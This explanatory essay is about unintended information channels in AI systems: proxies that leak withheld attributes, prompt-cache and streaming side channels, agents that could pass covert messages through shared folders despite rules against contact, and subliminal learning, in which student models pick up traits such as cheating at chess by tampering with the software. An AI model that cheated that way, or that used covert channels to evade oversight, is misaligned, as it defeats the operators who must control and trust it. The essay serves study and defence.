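# Unintended information channels in deployed AI systems: how threat models miss them and how to find them

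## The orchestra screen and the footsteps: what an unintended channel is

An unintended information channel is a feature of a system's behaviour that reveals something the designers meant to hide, though they did not design it to carry information. The time a server takes to reply can be one, as can the size of an encrypted message or a trace of someone's identity that survives in data after an engineer has deleted the names. Computer security has dealt with this problem for half a century. Such channels matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies now run AI models as shared services, train them on records with the sensitive fields removed, and connect them to other software.

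Before releasing a system, engineers often write a threat model, which states what the system must protect, from whom, and what those parties can see and do. They tend to leave out unintended channels because they work from the design, where a reply's timing is a matter of speed and a message's size is a matter of cost. The screen that American orchestras put between a musician and the jury at an audition is a much simpler system with the same problem.

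### The screen, the carpet and the shoes

Music directors once handpicked most of the players in the major American orchestras, largely from the male students of a small group of teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s the orchestras began to advertise vacancies and let committees of players judge the auditions. Many posts drew more than 100 applicants, where fewer than 20 would have been considered before. Jurors could still recognise a favourite by sight, so most orchestras also began to hide the candidates. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes candidates playing behind a heavy cloth hung in the hall, or behind something like a large room divider on the stage. Each candidate is identified by a number, and only the personnel manager knows which name belongs to it.

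The cloth has to let sound through so the jury can judge the playing. But the jury can also hear footsteps, and a listener can tell from the sound of a heel on the stage whether a woman or a man is walking on. Goldin and Rouse record two countermeasures. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to centre stage to muffle the steps. Where there is no carpet, the personnel manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes, and he then supplies what they call "compensating footsteps".

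The defence fails without the manager's walk. If only women crossed the stage in stockinged feet, silence would identify a woman as surely as heels did. The manager's steps make a woman's entrance sound like anyone else's, and carpet quiets everyone's footsteps. Both methods protect the candidate because the jury hears the same thing whoever is walking.

Playing style is another possible channel, but Goldin and Rouse think jurors rarely recognise a candidate by it, even though academics can often guess who wrote an anonymised paper. Candidates typically play for only 5 to 10 minutes, and the orchestra chooses the excerpts, which leaves little room for individuality. Orchestras generally have no standing audition committee that could grow familiar with frequent candidates. The whole committee also votes, so one juror's guess would not be enough to decide the result. The musicians and personnel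 managers they spoke to all denied that jurors could identify the vast majority of contestants, and said that jurors who guess are wrong more often than right.

This is reasonable, but it is testimony from people who run and rely on the procedure. A better test would have had jurors write down a guess for each candidate and compared the guesses with chance. The argument is also about identity, but what had to stay hidden was the player's sex, which takes much less information to guess. A juror with no idea who is playing could still pick up a hint of the player's sex from a cough or a breath.

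The screen also covered only part of the process. Before the live audition, members of the orchestra judged each candidate's résumé and often a tape. In the records Goldin and Rouse gathered, 84 percent of preliminary rounds, 78 percent of semifinals, and only 17 percent of finals were blind. The music director almost always attends the finals.

In a popular version of the footsteps story, the Boston Symphony Orchestra put up a screen in 1952 but kept choosing men until candidates took off their shoes. Goldin and Rouse confirm that Boston adopted a screen for its preliminary rounds in 1952, decades before the other major orchestras. But they report no comparison of auditions with and without shoes, and their roster figures fit the story badly. At Boston, Chicago and New York, women made up less than 10 percent of new players before 1970. Boston's share of women turned upward only a little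 before New York's, which climbed steeply in the early 1970s. These figures don't refute the story, because with a screen only in the preliminary rounds, the jury could still see the candidates when it made its final choice. But the shoe effect remains an anecdote until someone produces a primary source for it.

### Did the screen change who got the job?

Whether the screen helped women is a separate question, and people still argue about it. Goldin and Rouse collected the audition records of eight major orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995, covering 7,065 musicians in 588 rounds. A plain comparison of all the women with all the men gives an awkward result: women did slightly worse, relative to men, behind the screen than in open view. The two economists suspect that blind auditions attracted more women who were less qualified, though they concede in a footnote that they could not show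 this from the data. Their remedy is to compare each musician with herself. In outline, they estimate

P = α + βF + γB + δ(F × B) + other factors

where P is the probability that a candidate advances, F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and B is 1 when the screen is up. The coefficient γ captures what the screen does to everybody's chances, and δ, the number of interest, is the extra change for women. A separate constant for each musician absorbs her ability so far as it stays fixed over time, so only people who auditioned both with and without a screen help to pin δ down. These are the estimates with the full set of controls:

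| Round | Extra effect of the screen for women, in percentage points | Standard error | Entries by musicians who played such a round both ways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 | 639 |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | −2.5 | 25.1 | 55 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | 223 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 | 67 |

A standard error measures how far an estimate might stray by chance, and researchers usually want an estimate at least twice as large as its standard error. None of these four estimates is that large. Goldin and Rouse call the gains in the first and last rows statistically significant, which is true at the looser 10 percent level, but the loss in the semifinals is also significant at that level. To explain the loss, they suggest that committees wanted more women in the finals and could favour them only when they could see who was playing. That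 may be right, but they proposed it after seeing a result that ran against their main finding.

The data are thinnest for the finals. Among musicians who played finals both with and without the screen, the published shares imply that women won four of 17 attempts behind it and two of 23 without it. The claim that the screen raises a woman's chance in the final "by severalfold" rests on those six wins and two wins by men.

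For the audition as a whole, a completely blind process raised a woman's chance of being hired by about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. If real, this effect would be large, because the chance of winning any given audition is below 3 percent. The two economists also used the personnel lists of eleven orchestras, with 1,128 new players between 1970 and 1996. In these data, the screen was associated with a rise of 7.5 percentage points in the probability that a new player was a woman, or 30 percent of the total increase from about 10 to about 35 percent. The economists say this estimate is not statistically significant at any usual level.

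Goldin and Rouse argue from the weight of the evidence, since most of the estimates point the same way and nearly all are big enough to matter. Sceptics can answer that estimates this imprecise are compatible with a small effect or none. The fairest reading is probably that the screen helped women in some preliminary rounds and that the size of its overall effect is unknown. The data don't support confident claims that the screen transformed American orchestras.

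The regressions measure what juries did with their knowledge of a candidate's sex, not whether footsteps were a channel for it. A leak exists if a juror can learn the secret, even if no juror acts on it, and nobody in the study measured how much the carpet muffled the footsteps. Similarly, showing that a system reveals a secret doesn't establish how much harm the leak does.

### The hiring model that could "hear the shoes"

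Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about how machine-learning systems fail to do what people want, discusses a recruiting model that Amazon built and later abandoned. According to an unofficial summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Christian compares this case to the orchestra audition. The summary reports that Amazon trained the model on its past hiring data, and that the model learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" or the name of an all-women's college. After those obvious markers were gone, subtler patterns of language still let the model "hear the shoes", a phrase the summary credits to Christian.

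Training adjusts the model until its scores match the company's past decisions, so the model can learn a prejudice that nobody wrote into the code. If those decisions favoured men, anything more common on men's résumés helps the match, and the model gives it weight. If an engineer deletes the word "women's", the model can still use the college name, a choice of verb or a hobby. Each clue may be weak, but their effects multiply. Ten independent clues that each shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 turn even odds into about 58 to 1. Real clues overlap, so the true total would be lower, but the arithmetic shows why removing the two or three most obvious clues achieves so little.

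Fairness researchers call this redundant encoding, meaning that several fields in a record reveal the same attribute without being labelled with it. For example, a postcode, a school and an employment history can together stand in for race. Christian concludes in *The Alignment Problem* that "it's not enough to simply be blind to the sensitive attribute" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book).

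He adds that blindness can make matters worse. One engineer told him that managers kept stressing the need for models that were not skewed by sensitive attributes, but the company's privacy policy barred the engineers from seeing those attributes, so they could not tell whether their models were biased. The same problem arises outside hiring. To find out whether a system leaks a secret, a tester has to know the secret for at least a sample of cases, because the test compares the system's behavior with the true answer.

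A related case from the book shows how incomplete a targeted fix can be. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with words used in similar contexts close together, and they pick up stereotypes from their training text. Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Kalai and their collaborators tried to remove the stereotypes from neutral words such as "nurse" and "doctor" while keeping real distinctions such as that between "king" and "queen". According to Pedro Doria's wiki, later work suggested that some methods of this kind hid only the most obvious signs of stereotyping. "Nurse" might no longer be close to "woman", but it was still grouped with other stereotypically feminine occupations, which revealed the association.

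Christian uses the shoes to make a point about what a model can read in its inputs. Applying the image to threat models, and to people who watch a running service from outside, extends his point. The extension is natural because in both cases somebody blocked the route they had thought of and information got through by another, but the differences between the cases need some care.

One difference concerns motive. A threat model usually begins by naming an attacker, but the Amazon case had none. Nobody was trying to learn the applicants' sex; the training procedure picked it up because it was useful. An engineer could have honestly completed a list of attackers and still missed the problem. The other difference is repetition. A jury hears a candidate walk on once, whereas someone probing an online service can often send the same request thousands of times and average the results, so a signal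 too faint to notice in one trial can become plain. Goldin and Rouse's argument that 5 to 10 minutes of music gives too little to go on was therefore much stronger for juries than it would be for a server.

### The terms

The audition supplies an example for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | At the audition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret | Information that a designer wants to keep from a given observer | The candidate's sex and name |
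| Observer | Any party that can learn from the system's behaviour | A juror |
| Observable | Anything an observer can perceive or measure, such as content, size, timing, order, errors or absence | The music, the footsteps, a silent entrance |
| Unintended channel | An observable that depends on a secret although no designer meant it to carry information | Footsteps that differ between women and men |
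| Side channel | An unintended channel that leaks without any sender trying to communicate | A candidate's heels, heard by accident |
| Covert channel | An unintended channel that a sender uses on purpose to pass information | A cough that a candidate and a juror agreed on beforehand |
| Proxy | A feature of the data from which an observer can infer a withheld attribute | The sound of a heel, standing in for sex |

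Writing "the candidate's identity is confidential" in a threat model means little until the writer adds from whom and until when. The personnel manager had to know every name for the audition procedure to work, and the orchestras deliberately gave the jury the names after the last blind round.

"Observer" has to be defined broadly to include the Amazon case. An observer can be an eavesdropper on the network, another customer of the same service, or a component inside the system, including the model itself. Calling a model an observer means only that its output can vary with the secret, not that it is aware of anything.

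Side channels and covert channels can use the same physical signal. The click of a candidate's heels is a side channel if it is just a result of walking, and a covert channel if the candidate clicks in an agreed rhythm. The difference matters to a defender because a deliberate sender can adapt. If the defender muffles the shoes, the candidate can cough instead. When the sender is a program, "on purpose" means that someone wrote the program, or training shaped it, to have that effect on the receiver.

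Timing and footsteps come from a system while it runs, whereas a proxy is in the data before the system runs. An observer can use any of them to work out a fact that the designer withheld.

Two more terms say how good or bad a situation is. *Noninterference* is the property that changing the secret changes nothing the observer can see. The personnel manager was after exactly this when he walked across the stage: swap a woman for a man, and the jury should hear the same steps. *Leakage* is how much an observable tells an observer about a secret, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If a share p of the candidates are women, a juror who learns a candidate's sex for certain gains

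−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

Women made up about 37 percent of preliminary candidates in Goldin and Rouse's records, so footsteps could reveal at most 0.95 bits about a candidate's sex. Identifying one person among the 40 candidates in an average blind preliminary round takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The earlier doubt about playing style rests on this difference, because a few minutes of music could provide far less than 5.3 bits and still provide most of the 0.95 bits about sex.

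### Into a model, out of a service, between the parts

The channels that matter for AI systems run in three directions, and each puts a different party in the juror's seat.

Information can reach a model that was supposed to work without it. In this case, the observer is the model and whoever uses its output, and the secret is an attribute that someone removed from the data. Examples include the Amazon recruiting tool and medical images from which a model can infer facts about the patient that the images were not supposed to show.

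The secret in this direction need not be a personal trait. Pedro Doria's wiki retells a case from Christian's chapter on transparency, in which a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions about as well as dermatologists did. Researchers later found that rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions, because clinicians tend to place one beside a lesion that worries them. The network had partly learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, so it was picking up the clinician's suspicion when it was supposed to judge the lesion independently. The benchmark score could not expose the problem, because rulers were just as informative in the test photographs.

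A running service can also leak information to someone who was never meant to have it. The observer may be on the user's Wi-Fi network or work for an internet provider, and may see only encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the content of a message, but does not by itself hide that the message exists, when it was sent or roughly how long it is. An eavesdropper can learn something about the conversation from packet sizes and timing. This leak comes from how the service delivers the model's answers, so it can happen even when the model is working perfectly, and evaluating only the text of the answers will not reveal it.

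In the remaining direction, information passes between components of one system, or between users who share it. Two customers may send requests to the same machine, and one customer's requests can change how quickly the other gets a reply. Two programs that a designer separated on purpose may both write to the same folder. The audition had a weak point of this kind. The personnel manager held the list matching numbers to names, and Goldin and Rouse remark that he generally knew both the players and the conductor well. He could have told the conductor who was playing, and the screen would not have prevented it.

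These routes can combine. A hiring model may infer an applicant's sex from a résumé and use it in scoring. An outsider could then submit many invented résumés and learn from the scores what the model inferred. A defender who examined only the training data, or only the network traffic, would see half of that path.

The directions also need different repairs. When a withheld attribute gets into a model through proxies, deleting more fields soon removes useful information, because the college name that hints at an applicant's sex also describes her education. When a service leaks through timing or size, its operator can send messages at regular intervals or make them equal in length, but this adds delay or uses more bandwidth. When one customer's information leaks to another through something they share, the operator can give each customer a separate copy and pay for the extra hardware. Most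 such repairs are more burdensome than the carpet, which was cheap, and this is one reason a known channel can stay open.

### A deployed assistant, step by step

A single request to an AI assistant passes through most of the places where such channels arise. Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into her firm's assistant and asks whether either side can still withdraw. Her client's name and the fact that a merger is under discussion are both secret from nearly everyone.

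The firm's software first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive, from the firm's standing instructions, the agreement and the question, in that order. A cautious firm may replace the client's name with "Company A" before the text leaves the firm, which serves the same purpose as the orchestra's screen. The text still contains the town where the company has its headquarters, its line of business and the price, and together these proxies may well identify the company.

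The software then cuts the prompt into *tokens*, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Models take in and produce text as tokens, and providers commonly charge by the token. People who never see the text, such as the firm's accounts department, can therefore observe the number of tokens in a bill or usage report.

At the provider's data centre, the request reaches the *prompt cache*, which stores results from processing earlier prompts. Many prompts begin with the same long passage, such as the firm's standing instructions, and the service can reuse the stored results instead of processing that passage again. A prompt whose opening matches a stored one therefore gets its first word of reply sooner. The designers meant the cache to save time and money, but it also makes response time depend on what somebody sent earlier. If different customers share one cache, a stranger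 could send a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt, time the response, and learn whether the guess was right. The secret is the earlier prompt, the observable is the delay, and the stranger needs only the access that any paying customer has.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. With *streaming*, the service sends the text in small pieces as the model produces it, so the lawyer can start reading at once. Each piece is encrypted, but an eavesdropper on the network can still see its size and when it was sent. He therefore gets a long series of sizes and times, instead of the single size and time he would see if the service sent the whole answer at once.

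The assistant may also use *tools*, which are outside programs the model can call on, such as a search engine, a calendar or a database. To check a detail in the agreement, the model writes a request to look up the target company in a commercial register, and the surrounding software sends it. The operator of the register now sees a query about that company from a law firm's account. This exposes a fact the firm was guarding, even though no attacker has broken in and the query is just what the tool requires. Even if the query is encrypted, anyone watching the connection can see that the assistant contacted the register at that moment.

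Finally, the assistant may work as an *agent*, a model that runs in a loop and chooses each step from the results of the last, without a person approving each one. It may also pass parts of a job to other agents. Suppose the firm also acts for a rival bidder, and its rules forbid the agents on the two matters to share information. If both agents can list the contents of one folder, a new file name or a changed time stamp is an observable. When one agent's ordinary work happens to reveal to the other that a deal is progressing, the folder is a side channel. If an agent began to name its files so that the other could read a message in the names, the folder would be a covert channel. A rule that forbids the agents to send each other messages would cover neither case, because the design lists the folder as storage.

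## Experiments on what models read in data meant to hide it

The Amazon recruiting model detected applicants' sex from words that a careful reader could have spotted, but other models have recovered withheld information that people don't see in the data. Researchers first noticed this in medical images, when networks identified patients' sex and race from pictures in which doctors know of no reliable sign of either. More recent experiments show that language models can identify the author of an anonymous text, and that one model can pick up another's preferences from lists of numbers.

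### The retina and the X-ray

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the back of the eye, to look for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, asked whether the same photographs could reveal a patient's risk of heart disease. They trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients, labelled with facts such as sex, age and smoking status. They tested the networks on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service.

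The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random member of one category above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks' estimates of age in UK Biobank were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for assigning everyone the average age. Smoking was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.71.

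The team produced heat maps of the regions that mattered to each prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images without knowing which prediction each one illustrated. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks trained separately, so they may not show what the accurate networks relied on. The team also did not test how much blurring or cropping of the photographs would remove the signal.

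*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) lists several later studies of the same kind, including one in which Gerrits and colleagues examined how sex and age influence the predictions of other risk factors. Blood pressure rises with age, so a network that seems to detect blood pressure from the eye may partly be detecting age.

Researchers have tested X-rays much more thoroughly. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied whether networks could tell a patient's self-reported race. The figures below are from its preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). The researchers were initially puzzled that image-reading systems performed differently for different racial groups, since radiologists know of no reliable mark of race on an X-ray.

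The researchers trained networks on three collections of chest X-rays from about 244,000 patients in total. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. To check whether the networks were relying on a quirk of one hospital, such as a label in the corner of the image, the researchers tested each network on the other two collections, where it scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Networks also identified race from X-rays of the neck (0.92) and from chest CT scans (0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere). For mammograms and hand X-rays, the preprint gives conflicting figures, all between 0.82 and 0.91.

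The team then tested possible explanations for the signal, first by predicting race from other facts about the patient and then by damaging the images.

| Test | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Body mass index alone, without the image | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone, without the image | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age alone, without the image | 0.61 |
| Only X-rays on which doctors found no disease | 0.93 to 0.94 |
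| Brightest pixels, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| One ninth of the image blacked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Noise added to the test images | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Test images blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |

The researchers also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were visibly blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and at 4 by 4 pixels the networks still did better than chance.

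The low scores for noise and blur probably understate how much information survived. Those two tests used a network trained only on clean images, so some of the drop may be due to unfamiliar input. In the filtering tests, the networks trained on the filtered images and could adapt to them.

Banerjee and colleagues could not trace the signal to any single feature or region. They say human experts cannot identify race from these images, but the preprint's list of experiments includes no test of radiologists on the same images. The claim rests on clinical experience and the lack of any known marker. It is probably right, but such a test would have been easy to add and would have measured the gap between radiologists and the models.

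### Recovering an attribute and using it

If a network can learn to predict race from an image, the image contains information about race. This is only weak evidence that a network trained to find pneumonia uses that information.

Banerjee and colleagues got closer with a second experiment. They trained a network to detect disease, then replaced its final layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the values reaching it contained information about race. But it was trained to predict race, and the original layer may have given that information no weight. An untrained network of the same shape would be a useful comparison, since even random processing preserves some of the information in an image.

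The preprint suggests that models trained for other tasks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions, but none of these experiments tests that. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked at decisions directly and found that chest X-ray classifiers consistently missed disease more often in under-served groups of patients. A classifier that used race could produce this serious fault, but so could one that didn't, if some groups had less accurate diagnoses or fewer examples in the training data.

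To show that a model uses a cue, a tester has to change the cue, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes. For the skin-lesion network that treated rulers as a sign of cancer, a tester can easily do this by pasting a ruler beside a harmless mole and checking whether the score goes up. Researchers often retell a similar story about a network that learned to tell photographs with animals from those without. Photographers focus on the animal and leave the background blurred, so the network could do well by detecting blur. If blurring the background of a landscape with no animals makes the network report one, it is using the blur.

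This test is hard to apply to the X-ray case because nobody knows what to edit. The signal that reveals race has not been isolated, so it is hard to remove from an X-ray and hard to tell whether a diagnostic model relies on it. A tester can still compare error rates between groups, but that measures the harm without showing how it arises.

### Authors in ordinary text

People who write under a pseudonym usually withhold their name but mention their job, their city and the films they like. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models could identify people from such details. To be able to check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent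 with web search. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, and abstained in 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Picking out one account takes about 16.4 bits of information. The program could abstain when unsure, so the researchers reported both *precision* (the share of its guesses that were right) and *recall* (the share of people it correctly matched). At 99 percent precision, recall was 45.1 percent. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, reached 0.1 percent.

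People who write more are much easier to identify. The team also tried to match 9,781 Reddit users across film forums, using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, it found 3.1 percent of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These rates would probably be lower in practice. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say such accounts are easier to identify than most. In the Hacker News matching test, every person also had an account in the pool. Suppose only 1 in 100 did. At the published settings, the program makes a wrong guess for about 0.46 percent of the people it looks for. If that rate also held for people with no account in the pool, a search for 10,000 people would produce about 45 correct matches and 46 wrong ones, and precision would fall from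 99 percent to about 50 percent.

The hidden information can be a personal attribute rather than a name. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on synthetic social-media profiles of text and images, asking them to infer 12 attributes such as age, income and occupation. Human participants were right 36.28 percent of the time on average, and every model did better. Google's Gemini model scored 92 percent on occupation, while the humans scored 55 percent. Synthetic profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the scores.

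Models can also be confidently wrong about an author. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts whose authors' ages were on record, chosen because the style did not fit the age. The models misjudged the authors' ages, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Three texts are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the design separates age from style, which are linked in ordinary data because older people tend to write more formally. A model that has learned this pattern will do well on average but misjudge a teenager who writes formally.

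Removing names does little to prevent this kind of inference. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to protect themselves, notes that automatic text-cleaning tools work on explicit details, such as a city's name, but are not very effective when a landmark reveals the city.

Unlike the X-ray signal, most of these clues are visible to people. Lermen and colleagues say their models exploit the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but at lower cost. A threat model that assumed ordinary users were safe because investigators were too expensive is now out of date, even though the text contains no more information than before.

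### A preference passed on through numbers

Companies often train one language model on text written by another, because this is a cheap way to copy its abilities. The practice is called *distillation*, with the first model as teacher and the second as student. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can also acquire traits that the text doesn't mention. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeat part of it. It runs as follows:

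1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as more numbers to continue a list.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, which means that they train it a little further. This is the student, and it never sees the prompt about owls.
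5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count the answers.

A second student trains the same way, but on numbers from a model with no special prompt. This control measures how much training on numbers changes the answers by itself.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also trained teachers to behave harmfully. The students of these teachers picked up the harmful behaviour from numbers too, even after the filter had removed numbers with negative associations. Here, the trait is the secret, the student is the observer, and the numbers are a side channel, because the teacher is only doing its assigned task.

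Nobody can rerun the main experiments exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4.1 models that Cloud and colleagues used. Van der Weijden and colleagues used three smaller models that anyone can download, and trained each student on 10,000 answers. With Alibaba's Qwen, the effect was sometimes large. Asked for a favourite politician, the student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

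Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from the control's. It scored an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing, and they conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. Single sequences are indeed hard to tell apart, but a student is trained on 10,000 of them. If the small excess over 0.50 is real and the sequences are independent, summing the classifier's scores over the whole dataset would separate the two sources by about ten standard deviations, far more than chance would produce.

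Ordinary prose can also carry the signal. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models that each preferred a particular animal paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, but the effect for owls was not statistically significant. When the dolphin-preferring teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The researchers relied only on language models and their own spot checks to verify the paraphrases, so they may have missed subtle changes of tone.

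A taste for dolphins is a simple trait that anyone could induce with a short prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated ones:

- They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only its numbers answered in French on 23.5 percent of such prompts, and never on prompts with men's names.
- They trained a teacher to count letters and fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, while a control student stayed at 26.6. In a variant of the training, the student reached 59.8 percent.
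- They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, against 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for the controls.

In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. These probabilities reveal much more than the numbers alone, and someone who buys or downloads a finished dataset would not normally have them. The letter-counting student saw only text, so that experiment matches this situation more closely.

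### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models built on the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also gave a theoretical argument for why a shared start helps. In outline, let θ₀ be the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with which both models begin. Learning the trait moves the teacher a small distance ε in a direction v, the one that most quickly reduces the error on the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about εJv, where J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

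Δ = ηε JᵀJv

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own direction is

v · Δ = ηε ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student's step never moves it away from the trait, whatever the input. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the overlap is a dot product of two different vectors and can have either sign.

The argument covers a single tiny step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it holds over a full training run, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave the network ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three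 extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student still read an average of 55 percent of digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The student's training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit reading, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical ones. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, the student copied the three outputs just as well but read only 10 percent of digits correctly. This is good evidence that the component caused the digit reading, because removing it was the only change. The network was very small, though. The method also needs the digit labels, so a developer who didn't know what trait to look for could not use it as a defence.

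The mechanism in language models is still disputed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the owl prompt acts much like a fixed quantity added to the model's internal values, and that the student learns to add a similar one. When the researchers removed this quantity from the teacher while it generated its numbers, the trait mostly failed to transfer. On their account, a preference rarely passes between unrelated models because each represents "owl" differently. But Dubiński and colleagues found that no single added quantity fully reproduced the skills their students learned.

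Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the researchers' experiments, transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent without a system prompt.

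The newest work is evidence against the ideas that subliminal learning is only an artefact and that it requires the teacher and student to share an initialisation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. They then paired teachers and students that differed in known ways, and counted a run as a success only if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

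| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these success rates are well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting model, though it is usually weak without one. The models in these pairs are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the weak transfer between unrelated models would matter in a commercial model.

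Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers carry part of the signal. They replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroys any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived, but in OLMo only 5 to 36 percent did. Earlier work on larger models found that disturbing the numbers nearly eliminated the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites the original shuffling experiment as a sign that the signal is fragile. The carrier probably differs from model to model, which would make it harder to build a single filter for all of them.

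### What a reviewer can rule out

Language models can also pick up on incidental cues, such as an oddly tidy scenario, that a prompt comes from a test and not from a real user. Deleting the word "test" may therefore not hide the fact. Here, too, a developer who sees nothing suspicious in the prompt may conclude that it contains no cues the model could use.

A review that finds no signal is stronger evidence of clean data when the reviewer would have been likely to notice a signal. Suppose a reviewer notices a signal one time in ten when it is present and never reports one that is absent. If the odds were even beforehand, a clean review lowers the probability of a signal only from 50 to 47 percent. A person reading a list of three-digit numbers has almost no chance of noticing a preference for owls, so a clean review of such a list is almost no evidence that the preference is absent.

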